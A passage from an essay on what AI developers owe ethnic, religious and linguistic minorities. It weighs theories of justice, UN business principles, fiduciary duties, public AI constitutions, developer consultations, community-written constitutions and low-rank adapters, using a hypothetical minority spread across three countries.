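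A developer may still have duties to minorities even though no courts or voters can make it perform them, but the lack of enforcement affects what minorities should ask for. A seat on a panel is less valuable if the company can abolish the panel without explanation. A group may be better protected if the company publishes the reasons for its decisions and allows outside inspection, because broken promises are then easier to see.

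### AI in the basic structure of society

AI developers are not enough like states to have all of a state's duties, but some arguments for giving them duties do not depend on the comparison. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, draws one from Rawls. Rawls applied principles of justice to the "basic structure" of society, which includes its constitution, economy and property law. Outside it, people are mostly free to pursue their own aims. Gabriel argues that the basic structure now consists of people and technology working together, and that AI increasingly shapes it by helping to decide who gets bail, welfare, loans and job opportunities.

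Gabriel gives two reasons why justice applies to these uses of AI. The first is what Rawls called background justice. Many separate bargains, each acceptable on its own, can leave some people so poor that they have to take whatever the rich offer. Institutions need to correct this, and AI now shapes how they do it. The second reason is that these systems have a "profound and pervasive impact" on people's chances in life.

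A company using AI in these areas therefore needs to justify it with reasons that people with different beliefs could accept, not just its own goals. It should also test the system and explain in ordinary language how it performs. The system must respect equal liberties and give people a fair chance at opportunities, which can require more than treating everyone alike. For example, a hiring system that ignored race but marked down African American English would apply the same rule to every applicant, but it would fail Gabriel's standard if Black applicants had less chance of success than others of equal ability.

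Gabriel also applies Rawls's difference principle, which resembles the worst-off rule behind max-min training. Suppose the current benefits system gives the worst-off group 35 points on some scale of advantage, and a company offers two AI designs, one that would raise this to 40 and one that would raise it to 45. The principle requires the design that reaches 45, even though the other would also improve on the current system.

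A rule that favours the poorest would help many minorities, but only because they are badly off. A prosperous Sikh community would gain little from it. The community might appeal to self-respect instead, since Rawls counts the social conditions for self-respect among the goods that a just society distributes. But a developer could protect those conditions without consulting Sikhs, so Gabriel's argument supports fair treatment more directly than representation.

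It is also uncertain whether the argument covers an ordinary chatbot. Gabriel thinks that AI used for search and recommendations probably affects people profoundly enough, but is less sure about its role in background justice. Even outside the basic structure, AI must be compatible with just institutions. Rawls did not count the media as part of the basic structure, but he thought that society must organise them to protect people's fair chance to take part in politics. Gabriel adds the political theorist Langdon Winner's argument that when a technology has a great enough impact, citizens have a right to be consulted and to influence decisions about it. This is closer to a right to a say, but it belongs to citizens in general, and a minority could exercise it and still be outvoted.

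### Responsibility that grows with power

Young's work on responsibility gives disadvantaged groups more to appeal to. She thinks people who contribute to structural injustice through normal, acceptable behavior may not be to blame for it, but share a responsibility to work together to change it. By this reasoning, everyone who contributes to a model's default view of Sikhs, from internet users to AI engineers, shares a duty to help correct any injustice in it. But a duty shared so widely may not lead anyone to act.

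The political theorist Maeve McKeown makes the duty more precise by asking who has the power to change an injustice. In what she calls pure structural injustice, nobody does. An injustice is avoidable if powerful agents could change it but fail to, as with homelessness, which rich states could end. An injustice is deliberate if powerful agents keep it going for their own gain, as when multinational companies threaten to leave a country unless it keeps garment workers' wages low. She argues that powerful agents have a moral responsibility to act in the last two cases.

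*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) applies this distinction to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. It cites an analysis of 20 sets of test questions, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. A developer that wants a high score has little reason to pay for data about the rest of the world, so the bias in the tests affects the models too. No one planned this, and most researchers want good tests, but Branford and Kraft consider the injustice avoidable because large technology companies benefit from the system and have the power to change it.

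The same reasoning fits value elicitation quite well. A developer can't change what is on the internet, but it chooses its own survey prompts. It could add ten questions that disadvantaged groups suggested at almost no cost, so if their concerns keep being left out, the injustice is avoidable. Competition is a poor excuse for skipping such a cheap remedy, but a company might not be able to afford an expensive one, such as collecting speech in hundreds of small languages, if its rivals did nothing. Companies could share the cost of expensive remedies, which would fit Young's emphasis on acting together.

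This is a duty to correct an injustice, however, so a group could not rely on it just because it was small. The duty also doesn't settle whether the developer must give the group a say. Branford and Kraft warn that companies may include marginalised communities to improve scores on existing tests or to reach new markets, while ignoring those communities' own ideas of what makes a model good. A company could do this by adding test questions about Sikhism without asking Sikhs what a good answer would be.

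### What the United Nations expects of companies

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, states have a duty to protect people from human rights abuses, including abuses by companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding harm to those rights and addressing harm they are involved in. People whose rights a company has harmed should have access to a remedy. The principles are not legally binding, but they apply to every company, whether or not its government fulfills its own duty.

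The rights that companies should respect include the right of people in ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities to enjoy their culture, practise their religion and use their language with other members of their group. The official commentary says that companies may also need to consider UN standards on particular groups, such as Indigenous peoples. Minority rights are therefore a matter for AI developers as well as governments.

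To meet this responsibility, a company should look for ways its business could harm people's rights, act on what it finds, check the results and report on them. While looking for possible harms, it should consult meaningfully with groups it might affect. Among the arguments that do not compare a developer with a state, this one supports group-specific input most directly. A company whose chatbot might harm Sikhs has to consult them, even if they are not poor and have never suffered official discrimination.

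The principles also set priorities in a way that suits small groups. If a company can't deal with every harm at once, it should start with the most severe. Severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects, and whether anyone can undo it. Revealing a sacred story may affect only a few thousand people, but nobody can make it secret again. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* urges states to be especially vigilant about irreversible harm. It also calls their obligation to protect cultural rights at home non-negotiable, so a government can't leave the whole matter to companies.

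A company's responsibility is still narrower than a state's duty. A company does not have to help a culture flourish or pay for a minority's schools. It may also deny that a slanted answer violates anyone's rights, since a misleading sentence about kirpans does not stop a Sikh from wearing one. The case for a violation is stronger if such answers lead schools to exclude Sikh pupils, but someone has to show that they did. The principles also require only consultation, so a company could listen carefully to Sikhs and then reject what they propose.

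### What a developer owes its users

Lange argues that a developer can be in much the same position as a trustee. A trustee is one kind of fiduciary, someone who exercises judgement over another person's important interests when that person can't adequately protect themselves. A fiduciary must also have undertaken to act in that person's interest, which distinguishes fiduciaries from employers, who often have the same kind of power. Lange thinks developers do undertake this, regardless of the terms of their contracts, when they design assistants that seem concerned for the user and invite reliance. A developer can meet both conditions if somebody uses its general assistant for months and entrusts it with personal information.

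Four duties follow:

- loyalty, which forbids the developer to put its own interests, such as keeping people engaged, before the user's
- care, which requires informed judgement and an effort to discover harm that users can't see
- candour, which requires the developer to tell users about important facts and changes
- good faith, which limits the developer to purposes that fit the relationship the user entered.

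A developer can break these duties without harming anyone. A trustee who invests a client's money in a business she secretly owns does wrong even if the client profits. Lange thinks commercial assistants have a similar conflict of interest when engagement or sales figures influence how developers train them.

The developer owes these duties to each user as an individual, so a minority as a group has no claim to them. The duty of care gives the developer a reason to answer the worried parent accurately, which also helps the Sikh child. But if the parent would be happier with a classroom free of kirpans, loyalty to the parent does not protect the child. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work, and the child may not be a user.

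The duty of care can still lead a developer to look at groups, because a harmful pattern may show up only across thousands of conversations. Lange's main examples are users who gradually lose touch with reality or become dependent on an AI companion. If an assistant gave worse career advice to people who wrote in African American English, none of them could easily tell, but the developer could find out by comparing the advice different users received. The developer would owe the correction to each user, though it would have to study them as a group to find the fault. Lange notes that such monitoring also gives a company more power over its users. Minorities whom police have surveilled in the past may not want a company to record who they are.

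Good faith may limit the changes a developer can make in response to minority input. Lange thinks a developer shouldn't remake an assistant people already rely on just because the developer has formed its own view of what is good for them. But Lange allows changes that protect minors and other third parties, if protection is the real reason and the developer discloses the changes. A new rule about kirpans should qualify if it is meant to prevent harm to Sikh children, though a user might object that it imposes the developer's view of what is good for users. A general attempt to improve users' opinions of Sikhism might not qualify.

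### The case for leaving developers alone

Besides pointing to the lack of coercion, Himmelreich objects that broad participation duplicates existing institutions, uses up resources in a way that itself leads to injustice, and creates moral blind spots. He also thinks it is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to call for it, and would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. On this view, Sikhs should take their complaint about a chatbot to a regulator that answers to the public, instead of asking the company for seats.

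Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight common sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken. Maas and Moreno Inglés agree with Himmelreich that participation is expensive and that not everybody needs to take part in everything. But they want representative groups to have real power over the result, and point out that participants can seldom block a system entirely.

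Himmelreich mainly objects to the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. Asking a few Sikh organisations about one rule takes much less time and money than that, and it draws on knowledge that a regulator may not have. The point about duplication is stronger. If a public body could examine a chatbot's answers about minorities and order corrections, a separate process in each company might be unnecessary. But laws on AI mostly cover particular uses, such as hiring and credit, and often don't cover a chatbot's private advice to a parent.

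Developers can also claim the freedom to decide what kind of product they make. A company may build an assistant that is blunt, cautious or devout, just as a publisher may print only Catholic books. Lange gives developers wide latitude when they first design an assistant, because people sign up for it as it is. Minorities need this freedom too. A Sikh organisation that builds a model for Sikhs should not have to give Catholics and atheists a say in how the model explains scripture.

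Gabriel considers the objection that demanding public reasons for AI would leave too little room for private projects and experiments. He replies that requiring less justification does not necessarily make people freer, because a powerful technology can interfere with their lives. This reply is stronger when applied to a large company whose chatbot half a country uses than to a small religious developer. It is also stronger for some choices than others. A company's freedom to choose its assistant's tone does little to justify misdescribing a minority to millions of people. Duties to minorities should therefore grow with a model's reach and with the harm it can do to people who never chose it.

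A harder problem for a developer is deciding who counts as a people. States already disagree about this. A government may deny that a group within its borders is a nation, and may even treat the claim as a crime. If a global company consulted that group as a people, it could seem to take sides in a conflict it barely understands. It might also stop consulting the group if the government threatened to block its product. Few of the people affected could vote on the company's decision, and the next chief executive could reverse it.

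Accepting every government's list of recognised groups would be no safer, because a state that persecutes a minority is likely to leave it out. Letting any group declare itself a people would invite false claims. For most questions, the developer can avoid deciding which groups are peoples by asking whom an answer affects and how badly. Whether or not Sikhs count as a nation, they can explain what happens when a school treats a kirpan as a weapon.

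A developer that wants permission for its model to repeat a people's sacred story can't avoid the question of who speaks for them. If the people have their own parliament or council, the developer can ask that body. If two bodies claim to speak for the same people, the developer can wait, as it would if two peoples shared the story. It can also say that it is deciding only what its model will repeat, not who the people are.

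## How the duty could be divided between governments, developers and communities

A developer acting alone has to choose which groups to consult, listen to them and then keep its own promises. A government could require and supervise this, or communities could take over some of the work. The choice matters a great deal to a small minority spread across several countries, because no single government is responsible for all its members.

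Imagine 500,000 people who share a language and live in three countries.

| | Population | Members of the minority | Government's position on the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10 million | 300,000 (3%) | Recognises it and pays for schools that teach it |
| Country B | 30 million | 150,000 (0.5%) | Has no policy |
| Country C | 50 million | 50,000 (0.1%) | Calls it a corrupt dialect and bans it from schools |

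Teachers in all three countries ask the same chatbot whether to correct pupils who speak the language in class. The chatbot can describe the pupils' speech as a language with its own grammar or as a bad habit. Many members of the minority also want a chatbot that works in their language. Existing chatbots handle it badly because people have published little in it.

### A public constitution

Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, proposes that the public in each country help write a constitution for AI models, and that the law require developers to train every powerful model used there on it. People can see a company's principles when it publishes its own constitution, but Abiri thinks those principles lack authority because no political community took part in making them.

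The process would have four stages. The government would first teach people about AI through schools and public campaigns. People would then propose ideas and raise concerns at hearings and online. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and stakeholder representatives would draft the text in private so they could bargain freely. Finally, the public would debate the draft and ratify it, perhaps in a referendum.

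A special court would interpret the constitution. Anyone who thought an AI system had violated it could sue, and the court would add its rulings to a public collection of cases for developers to use in training. One of Abiri's examples is a lending system that rejects qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than white applicants with similar finances. Developers could use a ruling against that system to train later models to avoid the same pattern. But they can't retrain a model after every case, so a plaintiff who won might have to wait for the next model before anything changed.

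A country could enforce this by fining developers that ignored the constitution, or by protecting those that followed it from some lawsuits. Independent auditors could test the models.

Abiri reserves no role for minorities. Wide participation might still protect them. Abiri cites research on national constitutions which presumes that participation works like a supermajority rule, making harmful terms harder to adopt. But a referendum can pass with 60% support without any of the minority's votes, even in Country A. A seat in the private drafting stage would help minorities more, because its holder could explain the problem to the people writing the text.

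A representative panel would not reliably provide that seat. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests a council of 100 Americans who would train for three months and serve for two years. The US government would buy only models that followed one of the council's constitutions. If Countries A, B and C each chose such a council by lottery, the chance of it including nobody from the minority would be about 5% in Country A, 61% in Country B and 90% in Country C.

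The court would probably help the minority more than the vote would. One parent could sue over the chatbot's advice to teachers without first persuading the majority. But the judges would apply principles that the majority had ratified, so a parent might win in Country A and lose in Country C over the same answer.

Developers could also resist. A global company might leave a country of 10 million people rather than train a separate model for it, a problem that Abiri acknowledges but does not try to solve. In the United States, a company could cite the 1943 flag-salute ruling to argue that a compulsory constitution forces it to speak. That ruling protected Jehovah's Witnesses, but it might help a company avoid rules meant to protect other minorities. Abiri also describes the opposing view, that free speech law exists to keep public debate rich and lets the state counteract private power.

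### What the law requires now

Existing law requires much less. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, leaves stakeholders' participation in the design of AI systems to voluntary codes of conduct. Its rules for high-risk systems, which the EU is phasing in, require public bodies and some companies to assess how those systems could affect people's rights. The Act's preamble suggests they could involve representatives of affected groups, but doesn't require it. Anyone may complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, but bad advice to a teacher about a minority's language would not be a breach in itself. In late 2026, the United States still had no general federal law on AI.

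Some treaties on minorities are stronger, but they bind states rather than developers. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* lists several, including Europe's Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities (1995). Its members must create the conditions for minorities to participate effectively in public affairs, especially those that affect them. A member government that organised a public AI constitution would therefore have to consider how its minorities could take part, but a developer writing its own constitution would not. Countries can also stay out of the convention, as France and Turkey have.

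### When the government is the danger

Abiri wants a constitution to express the values of a particular political community. In Country C, most people may sincerely believe that the minority's language is a corrupt dialect. If they ratified a principle about national unity, the court could require developers to train models to tell teachers to correct pupils who speak it. The minority would then be worse off than if the country had no AI law.

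China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, can both protect and threaten minorities. They forbid content that promotes ethnic hatred or discrimination, but also content that undermines national unity. Officials could apply the second ban to a minority's account of its own history.

*Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) describes a ladder of public involvement in AI. At the bottom, people are only consumers. At the next level, companies take in some of their feedback, and above that, governments have control. For the 50,000 people in Country C, moving from company to government control would make things worse, because a foreign company has less reason than their own government to deny that their language exists.

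A company's ability to refuse a government can protect a minority. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) discusses a recent refusal. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk. A US appeals court upheld the designation in September.

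Abiri argues that public institutions should make decisions about military AI, which should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". This is persuasive where those institutions protect minorities, but in Country C they are the main threat to minorities, and a foreign company that resists them may be the only protection available.

A law would be less dangerous if it required developers to consult minorities but left the developers free to reach their own conclusions. It should also let each minority choose its own representatives, since Country C's government could otherwise nominate people who agreed with it.

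### Whom developers have consulted

A developer can use one process for all three countries. Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought outside views on their models' values, but neither describes giving a minority any power over the result.

Claude's constitution of January 2026 lists five people as authors, along with several Claude models and many other contributors. Askell and colleagues also thank external reviewers but don't name them. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, experts in law, psychology and philosophy helped. Anthropic's dialogues with religious and cross-cultural groups are the closest thing to input from groups rather than individuals. But the meetings that participants have described took place in March, after Anthropic had published the constitution, and the company calls this work an early phase.

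*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* criticizes the 79-page document for never mentioning *Collective Constitutional AI*, although that experiment had shown that the public could help write a constitution. Anthropic had already adopted one of the public's principles and had no obligation to use more.

Claude's constitution also does not say who has to approve amendments, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Mowshowitz would like Anthropic to promise always to consult the lead author and the latest Claude model, and to announce when it overrules either. A minority could ask for the same promise about rules that concern it. Even a good rule might not apply to every model, since some models for specialised uses don't fully fit the constitution, according to Askell and colleagues. If Country C's education ministry bought such a model for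 its schools, the minority would need to know which rules the model followed.

OpenAI has consulted more people, but as individuals. In February 2025 it reported pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and in August it published the results of a survey in 19 countries. Survey participants ranked the answers they were shown and could also write their own criteria for a good answer, so they could raise points that OpenAI had missed, though only about prompts it had chosen.

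Participants in OpenAI's survey disagreed with the Model Spec most often over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI says it is less likely to accept changes to the Spec's higher-ranking rules. Its reviewers also weighed risks that the survey could not reveal, such as large-scale political manipulation. These considerations are reasonable, but they left the company free to reject any proposal. OpenAI published the data, so an organisation representing a minority could at least check whether anyone had mentioned that minority's language.

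A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen chatbot users would probably include nobody from a minority of 500,000. If the chatbot has a billion users, including the whole minority, the chance that the sample contains none of its members is 61% (0.9995^1,000).

OpenAI suggests that later work could produce several defaults that reflect different values. That might suit members of the minority who use the chatbot themselves. But if the company set a different default for each country, the chatbot could give teachers in Country C their government's view.

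A developer that wanted to do better could pay organisations in Countries A and B to propose a rule, and publish its reply to them. It could interview people from Country C in confidence, since they might be punished for speaking openly. It could then have the chatbot tell users in all three countries how linguists describe the language, and mention that Country C's government disagrees. But the developer could drop the rule at any time, and might be more likely to if Country C threatened to block the chatbot.

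### Communities that write their own constitutions

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which helped to run *Collective Constitutional AI*, has since developed a method that any community can use. CIP's *Community Models* explains that members propose principles on Polis and vote on each other's proposals. Only principles with high support in every opinion group go into the constitution, as in the earlier exercise.

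When somebody asks a question, the model compares it with the constitution and drafts an answer. It then checks the draft against the constitution's principles and revises it before replying. This doesn't require retraining the model, so a community can use its constitution with a different model later. But the model can't learn a new language from the constitution, and the extra steps make each reply more expensive.

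CIP describes trials with three communities. Journalists in Sri Lanka wanted a model that could explain AI policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English, using local examples. Nigerian influencers wanted advice on privacy and misinformation that respected the country's different cultures and religions. People returning to society after long prison sentences wanted a model that would recommend speaking to a lawyer before speaking to a parole officer, because standard advice could put them at risk. For example, therapists who work for parole departments can pass on what they hear.

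The minority in Country C might need a similar rule. Advising a parent to complain to the school could be sensible in Country A but dangerous in Country C. But only 10% of the minority lives in Country C. If the software didn't identify them as a separate group, a principle that all of them opposed could pass with 90% support.

All three communities finished their constitutions, but many of the people who wrote them made little use of the resulting models. CIP thinks this is mainly because individuals can already get what they want from a leading chatbot by instructing it. Participants also found it easier to agree on broad values, such as fairness, than to say what a model should do differently. CIP now recommends starting with questions that existing chatbots get wrong. It thinks collective constitutions are most useful for systems that individuals can't adjust, such as AI tutors across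 a school district or tools for a court. The minority would therefore gain more by writing the rules for an AI tutor in Country A's schools than by writing a constitution for a private chatbot.

### Communities that own part of a model

Peter and Devlin (2025) argue in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that including more people in a company's process does not take power away from the company. They want some communities to control alignment themselves, using a low-rank adapter, which is a small addition to a model.

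A language model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers. A grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter leaves that grid unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner grids. If these measure 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, they contain 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4% as many as the original grid. Training only the adapter takes far less computing power than training the whole model, and the community can keep the adapter.

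Peter and Devlin imagine communities using adapters to control how characters from those communities speak in video games. A community would license its adapter to game studios and could withdraw the licence if a storyline was demeaning. Members who disliked the adapter could make another. Māori have similarly licensed data about themselves, which lets them decide who may use it and on what terms.

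For a chatbot that advises voters, Peter and Devlin instead prefer oversight by the state or an independent institution, with political parties and citizens taking part. If each party ran its own chatbot, voters might hear only views they already held. The teachers' question is closer to this case than to the video game, because most people who receive the answer are outside the minority, and an adapter that only the minority uses would not change the answers they get.

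Many communities also lack the money, time or skill to train an adapter. An adapter could reduce a varied group to a stereotype, and a community could use one to justify oppression as part of its culture. Peter and Devlin say researchers still need to test whether communities would find the results acceptable and whether an adapter can overcome biases in the underlying model.

### The cost of a model in a small language

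*From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) considers how AI could affect Hakka, a Chinese language that is losing speakers in Taiwan. If a chatbot handles Hakka badly, people may switch to a dominant language to get things done. They then write less Hakka, which leaves less text for training later models.

Another problem is that a fluent chatbot could replace local varieties of a language with one standard form. Chang cites a study of more than 880,000 texts in which AI rewriting preserved the main content but weakened signs of the writers' identities. The study does not show that this happens in Hakka, and Chang presents the whole account as predictions to test.

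Chang wants communities to have authority over who collects their language data, which mistakes matter most and who may reuse the results, not just to supply data or check a finished product. This is especially important for a language with several dialects, because a model can score well overall while working badly for speakers of one dialect.

Much of the cost would be people's time. Suppose the minority of 500,000 wanted 10,000 good answers in its language to train an adapter, and that writing and checking each one took half an hour. At €20 an hour, this would cost €100,000, or 20 cents per member. Country A's government could easily afford that, but the work would be a lot to ask of volunteers. If the model could barely use the language to begin with, the community would also need a large collection of text or speech, which could cost much more.

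The community would still depend on whoever made the base model, the general model underneath the adapter. An adapter works only with the base model the community trained it for. When a better model appears, the community has to train and test a new adapter or keep using the old model. If a company offers the base model only through its own service, the company can withdraw it. The community could avoid this by downloading an open-weight model, which it can keep and run itself, but it would have had no say in that model's original training.

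Control of a written constitution is easier to transfer. Anthropic lets anyone use the text of Claude's constitution for any purpose without permission, so the minority could copy it and add its own rules about language. The minority would then control its own version of the document, but it still wouldn't control Claude.

### The same minority under each arrangement

| | What the minority would get | Who could refuse | Who could complain |
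|---|---|---|---|
| Governments require input | Binding protection in Country A, perhaps nothing in Country B, and possibly a hostile rule in Country C | Each government, or a developer that leaves the country | Anyone in a country with an AI court, under principles the majority ratified |
| Developers provide it | One rule for teachers in all three countries | The developer at any time, or Country C by blocking the chatbot | Anyone, but with no right to a reply |
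| Communities shape their own models | A model in their own language that follows their rules | The community, by withholding its data or adapter, or the base model's owner, by withdrawing access | Members, to whoever runs the model for them |

Only the community's own arrangement gives the minority a real power to refuse, and only over what it owns. The community can keep its recordings out of a model, but it can't stop a teacher from asking a chatbot about its language or the chatbot from answering.

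These arrangements could support each other. Country A's government could pay for the language work and require developers to answer the minority's proposals, while leaving the minority to write them. The minority's organisation could collect the chatbot's bad answers from all three countries and submit them in Country A, where it has a right to a reply. If the developer corrected its general model, teachers in Countries B and C would benefit too. They might not benefit if the developer made a separate version for each country, so the organisation would have to keep testing the chatbot in all three.

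People in Country C would remain the least secure. Even if the government blocked foreign chatbots, they could run an open-weight community model on their own computers, though having it might be risky. The model would let them use their language in private, but their children's teachers would still be using a different chatbot.
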